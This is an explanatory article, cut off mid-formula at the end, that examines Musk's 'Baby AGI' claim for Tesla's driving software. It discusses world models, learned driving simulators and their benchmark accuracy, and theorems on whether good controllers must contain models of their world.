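# Is a self-driving system an early step toward general intelligence?

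## What is being claimed about self-driving and general intelligence?

On 18 October 2023 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, described the company's driving software as "Baby AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person. Musk explained, "It has to understand reality in order to drive." The fuller argument is that a machine must learn how the world works in order to drive, and that learning this is a start on general intelligence.

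Musk made the remark about Baby AGI on Tesla's third-quarter call with investors, during an exchange about legal liability. According to the transcript published by Insider Monkey, a finance website, the host read out a question asking whether Tesla would accept liability while its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software is driving, as Mercedes does for its Drive Pilot system. Musk answered that, judging by the lawsuits, many people assume Tesla is already liable. A colleague then said that the Mercedes system works only in Nevada and parts of California, at up to 40 miles per hour, behind another car, and not in snow or fog, while Tesla's was "meant to be holistic and drive in any conditions". Musk followed with the Baby AGI remark and added that very few people understood how profound Tesla's system was.

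At first, "general" described a system that could drive on many kinds of roads and in different weather, whereas in "AGI" it refers to a range of tasks. Musk moved directly from the first meaning to the second, and much of the later dispute is about the gap between the two.

When Musk spoke of Baby AGI, he referred to "the Tesla AI system" and did not name a version. Tesla had two at the time. Owners had driven more than half a billion miles with a test version, FSD Beta, while engineers were developing FSD version 12. In his opening remarks, which appear in Insider Monkey's *Tesla, Inc. (NASDAQ:TSLA) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript October 18, 2023* (2023), Musk called version 12 "end-to-end AI", with "photon count in, controls out". End-to-end means that engineers train one neural network to turn sensor data, in this case light reaching the cameras, into driving commands, with no hand-written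 stages in between. Musk described this as a large stream of data going in and a tiny one coming out, "compressing reality into a very small set of outputs", and compared it to human beings, who take in most of their information through their eyes. His reasoning appears to be that a system needs some grasp of what matters in order to discard nearly everything it sees.

### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ even in the press. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) describes AGI as handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at a level comparable to humans, and notes that researchers have not agreed on a threshold. Kanchwala (2026), in *Elon Musk Claims Tesla Will Be Among First to Achieve AGI*, describes it as handling any intellectual task that a human can perform, a much stricter standard. Both have in mind the kind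 of breadth found in an ordinary commuter, who can drive to work but also fill in a tax form, calm a crying child and learn a card game from a friend's explanation.

A world model is anything that predicts how a system's surroundings will change, including in response to the system's own actions. A driver who sees a bus signalling at a stop uses her world model to predict that it will pull out, and to predict what it will do if she speeds up to pass it. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, uses the term for systems that capture cause and effect and physical interaction, according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"*.

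A driving policy is the part of the system that turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking. "Brake when the brake lights ahead come on" is a very small one. In symbols, a policy is a rule a = π(o), where o is what the sensors report and a is the action. A world model has a different form: s′ = f(s, a), where s is the present situation, a is an action the car might take, and s′ is the situation likely to follow. (Since the future is uncertain, f usually gives probabilities for several possible outcomes.)

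A policy may use a world model, trying out several actions in f, comparing the predicted results and choosing the best. A world model that the policy holds and uses this way is an internal model. The formula a = π(o) does not require one, and the rule about brake lights works without any forecast. Developers also train separate world models, called learned simulators, to generate artificial camera footage on which a policy can practise. A company may own an excellent learned simulator even if the policy in its cars contains no internal model.

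The word "model" is also used more loosely. The chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* in Tesla's owner's manual describes the software as using camera input "to build a model of the area surrounding Model S". A world model in the sense used here must cover what happens next as well as the current surroundings.

### FSD and the levels of driving automation

FSD exists in two forms, and the one owners get is FSD (Supervised). When engaged, it attempts to drive the car to its destination, including through intersections, roundabouts and highway exits, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* support page. Tesla warns in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* that the feature does not make the car autonomous and that the driver must be fully attentive and ready to act at all times. The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage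 grows* (2026) reports that Tesla agreed to rename the feature Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

The other form drives Tesla's robotaxis, most of which have nobody supervising in the car. By October 2026 the robotaxis operated in parts of six US metropolitan areas, mainly on low-speed routes, according to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026); in the San Francisco Bay Area each car still carried a safety driver. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that a two-seat model with no steering wheel began taking passengers in a second city on 19 November 2026. Tesla now gives the second quarter of 2027 as the date for unsupervised driving in customers' own cars, and Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) adds that these cars will drive unsupervised only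 in districts that the robotaxi service already covers.

Engineers describe such differences with a six-level scale. *J3016* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines the levels by which parts of the driving are done by the human driver and which by the system.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives throughout | Automatic emergency braking |
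| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and watches the road | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects the system | A freeway feature that keeps both lane and speed; FSD (Supervised) fits here |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set limits | Takes over when the system asks | A feature for freeway traffic jams |
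| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits, and reaches a safe stop unaided if something fails | Rides as a passenger, or stays out of the car | Valet parking; a shuttle on a university campus |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a typically skilled driver could | Chooses the destination | None in service; the standard imagines a car that can use every mapped road in the US that a human could drive |

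A Level 5 car may still pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm or on flooded roads, because a human couldn't drive in those conditions either. Even so, LeCun wrote in a November 2026 reply to Musk, quoted by NDTV, that nobody had achieved Level 5. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says that no vehicle now on sale is fully automated, though Tesla has invited some customers to buy the Cybercab, its car without a steering wheel, with deliveries planned for December.

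The SAE levels of driving automation are a poor measure of intelligence. They describe how driving is divided between the person and the system, and the manufacturer decides which level a feature belongs to. In its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), SAE International says that a level reflects the role a system's designers intend for it, not how well it performs. The levels also don't measure how difficult the surroundings are. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has a much harder technical problem to solve. A car that moves from Level 2 to Level 4 takes over a duty from its driver, but it may do so by driving on easier streets.

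Level 4 driving can still involve human judgement. The standard allows for remote assistance, in which staff advise a driverless car that is stuck or cannot determine how to proceed. In one of its examples, the car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A person sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go on.

### Four steps from driving to general intelligence

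Musk's argument becomes easier to examine when it is split into four steps:

1. Driving well requires a world model.
2. A system that drives well has therefore learned one.
3. That model is useful beyond driving.
4. Extending it leads toward general intelligence.

The sentence about understanding reality covers the first two. Musk had already given an example of the third on the same call, when he said the "same software and approach" would enable Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, to do useful things. The fourth comes from the name Baby AGI.

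Step 1 fails if reactions are enough to drive well. Adaptive cruise control keeps a safe gap by repeatedly measuring the distance to the car ahead and adjusting the speed, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. A system with enough of these responses might be able to drive through a city, in which case driving well would show only that it had a large number of them.

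Step 2 infers that any system that drives well has a world model, because driving well requires one. This follows only if "driving well" means the same thing in both steps, and it may not. Step 1 is most plausible when the phrase means driving in every situation the road can produce, but the evidence about any actual car comes from the situations it has met. A system may handle those with a shortcut, a regularity that gives right answers on familiar data without tracking what causes them. The world model may also be outside the driving system, in a person who helps it. When a remote assistant recognises the empty bag and the car gets past it, the knowledge about bags came from the assistant. The same is true of a supervising driver who brakes in time.

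A network might learn a world model because it helps, even if it could have driven well without one. Refuting step 1 would therefore remove the reason Musk gave, but FSD might still contain a world model.

Even if it does, step 3 can still fail, because a model may be accurate but narrow. It might predict how fast a lorry stops and how a cyclist swerves round a pothole, but contain nothing about how a wet glass slips from a hand or why a colleague has taken offence. Or it might contain the right knowledge in a form tied to the height of the cameras and the way a car turns, so that a robot with legs could not use it. LeCun complained to Musk that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, and one reader answered that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. Human learners do not settle the matter, because in both versions they draw on general knowledge to learn to drive,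 while step 3 requires learning to drive to produce general knowledge.

Step 4 can fail even if all the others hold. A model learned from driving may help a robot cross a room and carry a box, but be no use for proving a theorem or drafting a contract. Developers might also get from there to general intelligence by adding something else, such as training on text, with driving contributing very little. According to TechSpot, LeCun told CNBC that he expects no reliable general agents until developers base them on world models. On this view world models are necessary, but they could still be far from sufficient, and the ones that cars might learn have no special importance. LeCun could therefore be right that world models matter even if the last two steps fail.

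Each step depends on the ones before it, so doubts about the steps accumulate. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80 per cent chance, provided that the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a chance of about 41 per cent.

### Three readings of "baby"

People who accept or reject the name may have different claims in mind, and what would refute one of them can leave another untouched.

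Musk spoke in the present tense, and taken literally, his words mean that the system already has a small general intelligence, as an infant already has a human mind. A lack of breadth would count against this claim, but clumsy driving would not refute it, since infants are bad at most things. To test for breadth, researchers could give the trained network a few examples of a task unrelated to roads and compare its learning speed with that of an untrained network of the same size. If the driving network learned no faster, it would be hard to see what was general about it. The same would be true if it drove much worse whenever a familiar street changed in a way that would not trouble a person who understood the scene.

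On the second reading, "baby" means something that grows. The current software need not be general at all, and the claim is that Tesla's method would produce general intelligence if the company scaled it up. Musk has encouraged this view too. In January 2025 he compared people who judged FSD by an old version to people who meet a toddler and expect it to stay one, according to Fortune (2025). On the 2023 call he said training was the limiting factor on progress, and announced that Tesla had finished a cluster of 10,000 specialised processors for it. It would count against the claim if driving improved as developers multiplied the data and computing power, but performance at everything else stayed flat. A fair test would need to fix the scale and the tasks in advance, because a defender could otherwise always ask for more scaling.

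On the most modest reading, driving is one useful source of data and skill among others. Kanchwala reports an argument from Musk that can be taken this way, that Tesla's millions of cars record the physical world in three dimensions, which text and images alone do not supply. The modest claim could be true even if steps 1 and 2 were false, because the recordings might teach some other system a great deal while the policy in the car remained a set of reactions. To test it, researchers could train two robots in the same way on equal amounts of data, including road recordings for one and different video for the other. If the road recordings gave no advantage on any task outside driving, there would be little reason to single driving out. An advantage would still not be enough to justify the word "baby", since video from kitchens or warehouses might help in the same way.

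## What world models do self-driving systems contain, and how accurate are they?

Musk's argument is about a world model inside the car. Such a model may exist only as patterns of numbers in a network, which makes it hard to find. A learned simulator in a data centre is easier to study because it produces video that outsiders can watch and measure.

### A child behind a parked van

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 10 metres per second (about 22 miles per hour) when a child steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. The software's design determines how much of the next few seconds it predicts.

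Many self-driving systems divide the work of driving into stages. The driverless cars that Dmitri Dolgov, now co-chief executive of Waymo, worked on in 2007 already had separate perception and planning components (George and Dolgov, 2024, *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver*). In such a system, a detector draws a box round a child crossing the road and estimates her position and speed. A predictor then lists the paths she might take and gives each a probability, perhaps 70 per cent that she keeps crossing, 20 per cent that she stops and 10 per cent that she turns back.

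The planner tests possible actions against those paths. If the child is 2 metres from the car's path and walks at 1.5 metres per second, she will enter it in about 1.3 seconds, and a car that holds its speed will reach her in 1.5 seconds. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second, it travels 5 metres during the delay and 8.3 metres while braking, and stops 1.7 metres short of her. The planner chooses to brake, and a controller turns that decision into brake pressure.

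An engineer can read every number in this chain, so the forecast is explicit, but it may still fall short of a full world model. Many predictors estimate the child's path before the planner has chosen an action, so they give the same probabilities whether the car brakes, swerves or sounds its horn. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes between predicting what is likely to happen next and predicting what would happen if one took a particular action. A predictor can do the first well using patterns in past traffic and still be unable to do the second.

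Some of the knowledge in a staged system is implicit. The predictor is usually a trained network, and it may have learned that children change direction more suddenly than adults without anyone programming this in. But the system can represent only the kinds of things its designers provided for. It can't detect a child hidden behind a van, and it treats the space there as empty unless an engineer has added a rule for hidden spaces. If a ball rolls out, the detector may report a small moving object, but the later stages may have no way to infer that a child could be running after it.

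An end-to-end network can turn camera images into driving commands without producing boxes or a list of paths. In the street with the van, its only explicit output is the command to brake. Some of the numbers passed between its layers may track the child, or the hidden space behind the van, because doing so makes the output more accurate. A network trained on many careful human drives may even slow down before anybody appears. It might do this because it tracks the hidden space, or only because narrow streets and low speeds go together in its training data, and someone watching from the pavement couldn't tell which.

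Oh uses the term "implicit world model" for a network whose representations carry predictive information but which has no separate predicting function. Researchers cannot give such a network the action "swerve left" and get back the predicted consequences, nor can they see a comparison between braking and not braking. They have to look for the forecast indirectly, by analysing the network's inner activity or by changing the scene and watching how the driving changes.

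A vision-language-action model processes images and text, and produces sentences as well as driving output. For the same scene it might write, "A child is stepping out from behind the van and may keep walking, so brake." This forecast is explicit but coarse. It doesn't include the 1.3 seconds on which the braking depends, so the timing must come from the part of the network that nobody can read. But text describes many situations that driving logs rarely contain. A model trained on text about children chasing balls might slow down for the ball, where the staged system detected only a small object.

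When a vision-language-action model brakes and gives a reason, that reason may have had no effect on the braking. The model can learn to produce a sensible explanation and a sensible action separately from the same images, much as a person can brake by reflex and explain it afterwards.

An internal model is optional in all of these designs, and some research systems include one. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes LCDrive, which alternates several times between proposing an action and predicting its result before it chooses a path. With the child in the road, it could propose holding speed, predict the result, propose braking, predict again and then choose. A related system, FutureX, uses its world model only when a scene is complicated enough to need it.

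LCDrive makes its predictions in a compact numerical code rather than in images, and in principle such a code can leave out most of what a camera records. Zidan and colleagues note that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, reached superhuman performance in several domains with a model that predicted only the quantities it needed for planning. A car could therefore have a useful internal model without being able to generate video.

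### How a learned simulator works

A learned simulator takes the last few camera frames and a proposed action, such as steering two degrees to the left at a steady speed, and generates the next frames. It then adds those frames to its record of the past, takes another action and generates again. With o for a camera frame and a for an action, one turn of the loop is

oₜ₊₁ = f(…, oₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ)

and the next turn uses the generated frame oₜ₊₁ as if a camera had recorded it. Oh calls a sequence produced this way a rollout, and keeps the word trajectory for what happens in the real environment.

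Most of these simulators work on compressed codes rather than directly on pixels. In Oh's general scheme, an encoder compresses each observation into a short code, a dynamics model predicts the next code, and a decoder turns codes back into images. Another component carries a memory forward from step to step, which the simulator needs when something goes out of sight. If the child steps back behind the van, the latest frame contains only a van and an empty road, and the simulator can bring her back only by using the memory. The dynamics model usually draws its prediction at random from a range of possibilities, so the child may walk on in one rollout and stop in the next.

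Mistakes accumulate in a simulator because each step starts from the output of the one before, so a simulator that is very good over one second can be useless over a minute. If it generates ten frames a second and each frame has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, a 20-second rollout has only about a 13 per cent chance of having no serious faults.

Developers accept this difficulty because they cannot test a new policy on recordings alone. Suppose a company's car once braked for the child and recorded the event. If a new version of the software brakes half a second later, the cameras would record different images from that moment on, and the original recording does not contain them. Dolgov made this point in 2024 when he explained why Waymo needs closed-loop simulation, in which the policy's actions change what happens next. He said engineers can also use simulation to turn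 one recorded event into thousands of variations and to invent situations that no Waymo car has met. At the time, Waymo had driven more than 15 million miles on the road with no human driver, and tens of billions in simulation.

George and Dolgov also argue that a simulator needs realistic sensor data, and pedestrians and other drivers who behave as real ones do. Events must also occur about as often as they do in the world, or developers must at least know how often that is. If a child ran out from behind every tenth van, a policy trained in the simulator would learn to crawl past parked vehicles, which is safe but would make trips very slow.

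A good simulator needs realistic pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, so, as Dolgov observed, a company ends up modelling them in order to build its own driver. The driver doesn't necessarily contain those models, because the simulator stays in the data centre after training. During training, the simulator supplies frames, the driving policy supplies actions, and a training procedure adjusts the policy to make good actions more likely. After practising on ten thousand simulated children and vans, the policy may have learned to forecast what children do, or it may only have learned to brake whenever a small upright shape appears beside a large one.

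The same caution applies to distillation, in which developers train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Dolgov said Waymo does better by training a huge model and distilling it into one that fits in the car than by training a small model directly. If the small network learns to copy only the large network's chosen paths, it may not learn the forecasts behind them.

### What the companies have described

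#### Tesla

Tesla gave its first structured public account of its driving network in October 2025, when Ashok Elluswamy, the head of its AI software, spoke at ICCV, a computer vision conference (Elluswamy, 2025, listed on an executive-interview website in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*). At CVPR, another computer vision conference, in June 2026, he described a single large network that runs 36 times a second and takes in camera video, sound, navigation and the car's own motion, according to Sina's *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (2026), a Chinese account of the talk.

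Elluswamy used arithmetic to show how hard the problem is. Seven cameras recording 36 frames a second at 5 million pixels each produce about 38 billion pixels in 30 seconds. The network handles the image in blocks of five pixels by five, which leaves about 1.5 billion units, though Elluswamy gave the total as roughly 2 billion. The network reduces these to two numbers, for steering and acceleration. Musk had described this compression in 2023. It means the network must discard almost all of its input, but the figures don't show how it selects what to keep, and a network relying on a shortcut would also discard a great deal.

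The network also has side outputs that people can read. Sina lists vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, traffic lights and signs, lanes, speed limits, and the probability that other road users will interact with the car. It also lists three-dimensional occupancy and flow, meaning which parts of the surrounding space are full and how their contents are moving. If a child were half out from behind a van, the network could report a small filled volume moving towards the lane, and perhaps a high probability of interaction. That is more informative than a braking command and comes close to a forecast, but none of the listed outputs predicts what the child would do if the car acted differently.

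To illustrate the system's foresight, Elluswamy showed a clip of a child on a bicycle falling towards the lane and the car slowing early to avoid him. In a second example, the network produced reasoning in words at a road closure, concluding that a detour sign and barriers blocked the way ahead and that the car should turn left because the sign pointed left. Sina likens this to Alpamayo, Nvidia's driving model. On this account, Tesla's software combines an end-to-end network with the verbal output of a vision-language-action model. But Tesla selected the clips, and they cannot show whether the words influenced the steering.

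Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD on 21 November 2026. It has a new vision encoder, the part that compresses camera images into features for the rest of the network. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) credit this encoder with a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or given a baseline for the improvement. Musk had also said that version 15 would have about ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the previous version, but Tesla had not published a count at the release, according to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*.

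The most interesting evidence about world models in version 15 comes from its new display, Reality View, which replaces the computer graphics on the car's screen with generated video of the surroundings, as if from a camera floating above the roof. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026) reports Musk's explanation of the architecture. A model with about 3 billion parameters produces the driving actions, and a separate model with about 1 billion parameters draws the display. Both use the same encoder. The display model makes each new picture by adding random noise to the last one and then removing the noise, guided by features from the encoder.

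Tesla has also said that the network that drives the car produces the view. The two statements are compatible if "network" includes the shared encoder, but they suggest different things to an owner watching the screen. DonanımHaber's *Tesla, otomobillerinde 1 milyar parametreli yapay zeka modeli çalıştırıyor*, a Turkish report, concludes that the display does not show what the driving model perceives, and that the car may have detected an object missing from the picture. Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View'* (2026) reports glitches in the images and confusion among owners about what the car sees. The display is therefore weak evidence of what the driving model has registered, whether it shows a child or an empty road.

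Musk wrote that Tesla had had "a ~pixel-perfect world model since last year", which it uses to generate synthetic data, and that the car runs a much smaller version. Teslarati took this to mean that the version in the car "predicts what happens next", which goes further than Musk's quoted words. He called the small version a conditional mean-flow model (a type of fast image generator) that works from recent encoder features, and DonanımHaber identifies it as the model behind Reality View. If that is right, the version in the car is an offshoot of the learned simulator that draws the present scene for the people inside. Teslarati found that the picture lagged a fraction of a second behind the view through the windscreen. Musk's description does not mention the driving model using this version to choose actions. The driving model may make forecasts of its own, but Reality View is not evidence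 that it does.

The large simulator does respond to actions to some degree. At NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in December 2025, Tesla (2025) invited visitors to drive with a steering wheel through a world that its video model generated as they went. The only evidence of how faithfully the model responds is Tesla's own claims.

#### Waymo and Wayve

Dolgov said in 2024 that Waymo combined large end-to-end models with vision-language models, which it used for their general knowledge of the world. It usually built the models in stages but could train all the stages together. He thought such a system was enough for a great demonstration or for driver assistance, but not for removing the driver, because the models sometimes hallucinate and are weak at planning towards a goal and at operating in three-dimensional space. Waymo therefore added other components around them.

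In a December 2025 post, Waymo described its foundation model as having a fast part that fuses sensor data and a slower vision-language part for unusual scenes, both of which feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. If the company's description is accurate, a Waymo car approaching the van does explicitly forecast the child's movements, though the forecast might not include how she would respond to the car. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model. The simulator generates data for lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) as well as for cameras, and engineers can change the car's actions and rerun an event.

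In 2023 the British company Wayve introduced GAIA-1, a learned simulator that generates driving video from earlier video, text and actions. GAIA-2 followed in March 2025, adding several simultaneous camera views and finer control over the scene. In December 2025 Wayve presented GAIA-3 chiefly as a tool for testing its driving software. In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) place GAIA-1 and GAIA-2 among models that learn compact codes for geometry, occupied space and motion. These simulators are separate from the network that drives Wayve's cars.

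### How accurate are learned simulators?

Before anyone had a good benchmark for driving, Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested whether video generators learn physics. For *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), they trained models on computer-made videos of two-dimensional shapes that moved and collided according to exact laws, so every error could be measured. The models predicted almost perfectly when a test resembled the training data, and they improved with scale on new combinations of familiar elements. They failed when speeds or sizes fell outside the training range, and making the models larger didn't fix this. They seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a general law, with colour counting for more than speed in the match.

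Those were small models and toy scenes. WorldLens, a benchmark that Liang and colleagues published in December 2025, tests simulators on street scenes, where nobody can write down the correct next frame. It therefore measures five aspects of the generated video, using 24 scores. Generation covers whether the frames look real, stay steady and agree between cameras. For reconstruction, software tries to build one consistent three-dimensional scene from the video and then views it from new positions. Action-following runs a ready-made driving policy in the generated world. The downstream tasks are jobs such as detecting objects, done by software trained on real footage. For human preference, ten annotators rated the videos from 1 to 10 for realism, physical plausibility, consistency and safe behaviour.

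The table gives one score from each aspect, with the best result and the benchmark's ceiling for comparison, if there is one.

| Aspect | Example of a score | Best model | Result | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | A classifier's confidence that vehicles and pedestrians look real | OpenDWM | 36.3% | 60.2% |
| Reconstruction | Picture quality from new camera positions | DiST-4D | 43.1% | 45.7% |
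| Action-following | Share of a route that the policy completes | RLGF | 13.5% | None given |
| Downstream tasks | Detection of objects in three dimensions | DiST-4D | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| Human preference | Physical plausibility, rated from 1 to 10 | DiST-4D | 2.58 | 10 |

None of the six models tested leads on every measure. The annotators gave OpenDWM the highest marks for realism, at 2.76 out of 10, but its video produced the lowest object-detection score. DreamForge generated the most convincing pedestrians, with a classifier confidence of 77 per cent compared with 49 to 57 for the other five, but its vehicles were less convincing than OpenDWM's. If a company rehearses the scene with the van in a simulator that renders the child convincingly but lets the van change shape, the driving policy could learn the wrong thing about both.

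The action-following results are the most relevant to driving, and they are very uneven. Liang and colleagues first tested the policy in open loop, scoring its decisions without letting them move the car. On generated video from the best models, the policy's planned paths had an average error of 0.53, against a best achievable error of 0.51, and its scores for safety, progress and comfort ranged from 71 to 79 per cent. Judged by this test alone, the generated video was nearly as good as real video. They then let the policy's decisions move the car, so the simulator had to generate what the cameras would see from each new position. The policy completed only 7 to 14 per cent of its route before it hit something, left the road or ran out of time. The best model's combined score, which is the driving score multiplied by the share of the route completed, was 0.785 × 0.135, or about 10.6 per cent.

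Liang and colleagues conclude that present simulators cannot replace real data for this kind of control. However, their result does not show how much of the shortfall comes from the simulators, because the driving policy can also make mistakes and there is no measure of how well it would perform in a perfect simulator. The closed-loop test also covered a different selection of models from the tests of generation, with only MagicDrive and DreamForge in both. OpenDWM and DiST-4D, which did best on several of the other measures, have no closed-loop score in the comparison. The models come from published research and do not include the simulators of Tesla, Waymo and Wayve, which may be considerably better.

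Chen and Zhu (2026) argue in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* that we should expect the mismatch between looks and behaviour. They distinguish errors of appearance, such as a blurred texture, from errors of dynamics, such as a glass that shatters before it hits the floor. A viewer may forgive both, but someone who uses the model to make decisions can tolerate only errors of appearance. Models that predict flat images are liable to lose objects that leave the field of view, invent things in places the camera hasn't seen and drift over time. The child behind the van presents this kind of problem, because no pixels represent her for part of the scene.

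Their paper is a survey whose extended example is medicine, so it adds an argument about driving simulators but no new measurements of them. Chen and Zhu's claim that visual fidelity is necessary but not sufficient for a world model also seems too strong, because they praise V-JEPA, a system from Meta that predicts abstract codes instead of pictures. They report that object permanence (the fact that things continue to exist when out of sight) can emerge in such a system without anyone programming it in. If so, the failures that Kang and colleagues found may come more from training a network to produce pixels than from learning from video. An internal model may therefore not need convincing images, although a simulator for testing a camera-based policy does.

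For training a driving policy, the most important test is whether the generated scene responds correctly to a changed action. An experimenter could run the simulator twice from the same frames, with the child just visible beside the van, changing only the command: brake in one run and hold speed in the other. She would check whether the car's motion in the video matches each command and whether everything the command should not affect, such as the van and the child's existence, stays the same. WorldLens comes close to this test with its closed-loop runs, but they don't separate the policy's mistakes from the simulator's.

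A simulator can fail such a test even when every frame looks right. In its training data, drivers mostly braked for the child, so it has few examples of what happens when the car holds its speed. Footage of a car moving steadily down a street usually shows a clear road ahead. The simulator may therefore generate frames in which the child steps back or fades into the side of the van, and a policy trained on those frames would learn to expect children to get out of the way.

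## Does driving require a model of the world?

If Musk is right that a car has to understand reality to drive, every policy that drives well contains a world model, even if its designers didn't build one in. Since 1970, researchers have tried to prove similar claims about anything that controls its surroundings, and their proofs show what we have to assume about a driver to conclude that it has a world model.

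### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt is by two researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby define a regulator as something that keeps an outcome steady while other events disturb it. Suppose a cruise control has to hold a car's speed on a road that is sometimes flat, sometimes uphill and sometimes downhill. The slope and the throttle setting together determine the speed. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

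H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is how often each outcome z occurs. If the car goes too slowly, correctly and too fast equally often, the entropy is about 1.58 bits. If it always goes at the same speed, the entropy is zero, and the best regulator is the one that gets it lowest.

The proof is short. Suppose a cruise control sometimes opens the throttle fully uphill and sometimes halfway. If the two settings give different speeds, using one more and the other less would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, so a regulator that mixes them cannot be the best. If they give the same speed, the regulator can drop one without performing worse. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has exactly one response to each condition: fully open uphill, halfway on the flat, nearly closed downhill. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from the system's events to the regulator's actions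 a model.

They concede that other regulators can do equally well without being models, though only by being more complicated than necessary. The more serious objection is that what the theorem calls a "model" can be just a policy, a = π(o), such as a list of throttle settings for different slopes, which predicts nothing. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that even a mapping that assigns the same action to every state would satisfy the theorem.

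Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the 1970 paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had seen on a maths paper. A reader of his post imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that fights the rubbish succeeds only some of the time, so the outcome varies. A regulator that does nothing gets filthy streets every time, which is the lowest possible entropy, so it counts as good under the theorem. A self-driving car that never left its parking space would count as good for the same reason. Wentworth replied that one can define the outcome so that minimising its entropy amounts to maximising whatever one values, but he agreed that the original proof does not work with that change.

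His own repair adds a condition that the regulator must store information before it learns which of many tasks it will face. Similarly, a driver who glances in her mirror doesn't yet know whether she will have to brake, change lanes or carry on. If any detail of the scene might matter, she does best to remember as much of it as she can. In this version, the variety of possible tasks forces the regulator to hold information about the world.

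Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting condition, it stays within an acceptable range forever, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. They prove that an observer can always interpret any good regulator's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, which change consistently as sensor readings arrive. The model therefore lies partly in the observer's interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. For example, a heater that is always on, in a climate where that happens to keep the room comfortable, has one internal state, so the observer can attribute to it only one unchanging belief, roughly that the weather is of a kind that constant heating can handle.

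This lets Virgo and colleagues account for the many simulated creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. But it does little to support Musk's argument, because a car that has a model only in the sense that a heater does is not an early step toward general intelligence.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove something much closer to Musk's claim. Their agent has at least two actions and acts in an environment with a finite number of states, which it fully observes. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A table of all these probabilities, accurate to within a known error, counts as a world model. It corresponds to the function f that predicts the next situation from the present one and an action.

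Someone gives the agent a goal, such as reaching a certain state in the next step or reaching it eventually. Goals can form a sequence ("reach the depot, then the charger") or offer alternatives ("or else reach the garage"). The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so this example has depth 2. Richens and colleagues do not require perfection. They assume a regret bound, which limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy:

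P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy achieves it).

With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time on a goal that the best policy achieves 80 per cent of the time. The bound must hold for every goal up to depth n. The theorem places no condition on how developers built or trained the agent.

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets and watches which ones it takes. For example, a car on a narrow street repeatedly meets oncoming vans at a gap between parked vehicles. When the car edges forward, the van gives way with probability 0.7, and the experimenter wants to find that number by studying the car's policy. She sets a goal with two alternatives: turn on the radio and then have at most k of the next ten vans give way, or turn on the heater and then have more than k give way. The radio and the heater do not affect the vans and only show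 which alternative the car has chosen.

With k = 6, the heater is the better choice, because the chance that more than six of the ten vans will give way is about 65 per cent. With k = 7, the radio is better, because the chance that at most seven will give way is about 62 per cent. An agent that follows the best policy therefore switches from heater to radio at k = 7. The experimenter can use this switch to estimate that the probability of a van giving way is about 7 in 10, without looking inside the network or watching any vans.

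A less competent agent gives a blurrier answer. If δ = 0.5, the agent may take the worse bet whenever its chance is at least half as good as the better one's, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8. The theorem limits the error in general, where P is the true probability and P̂ the recovered one:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

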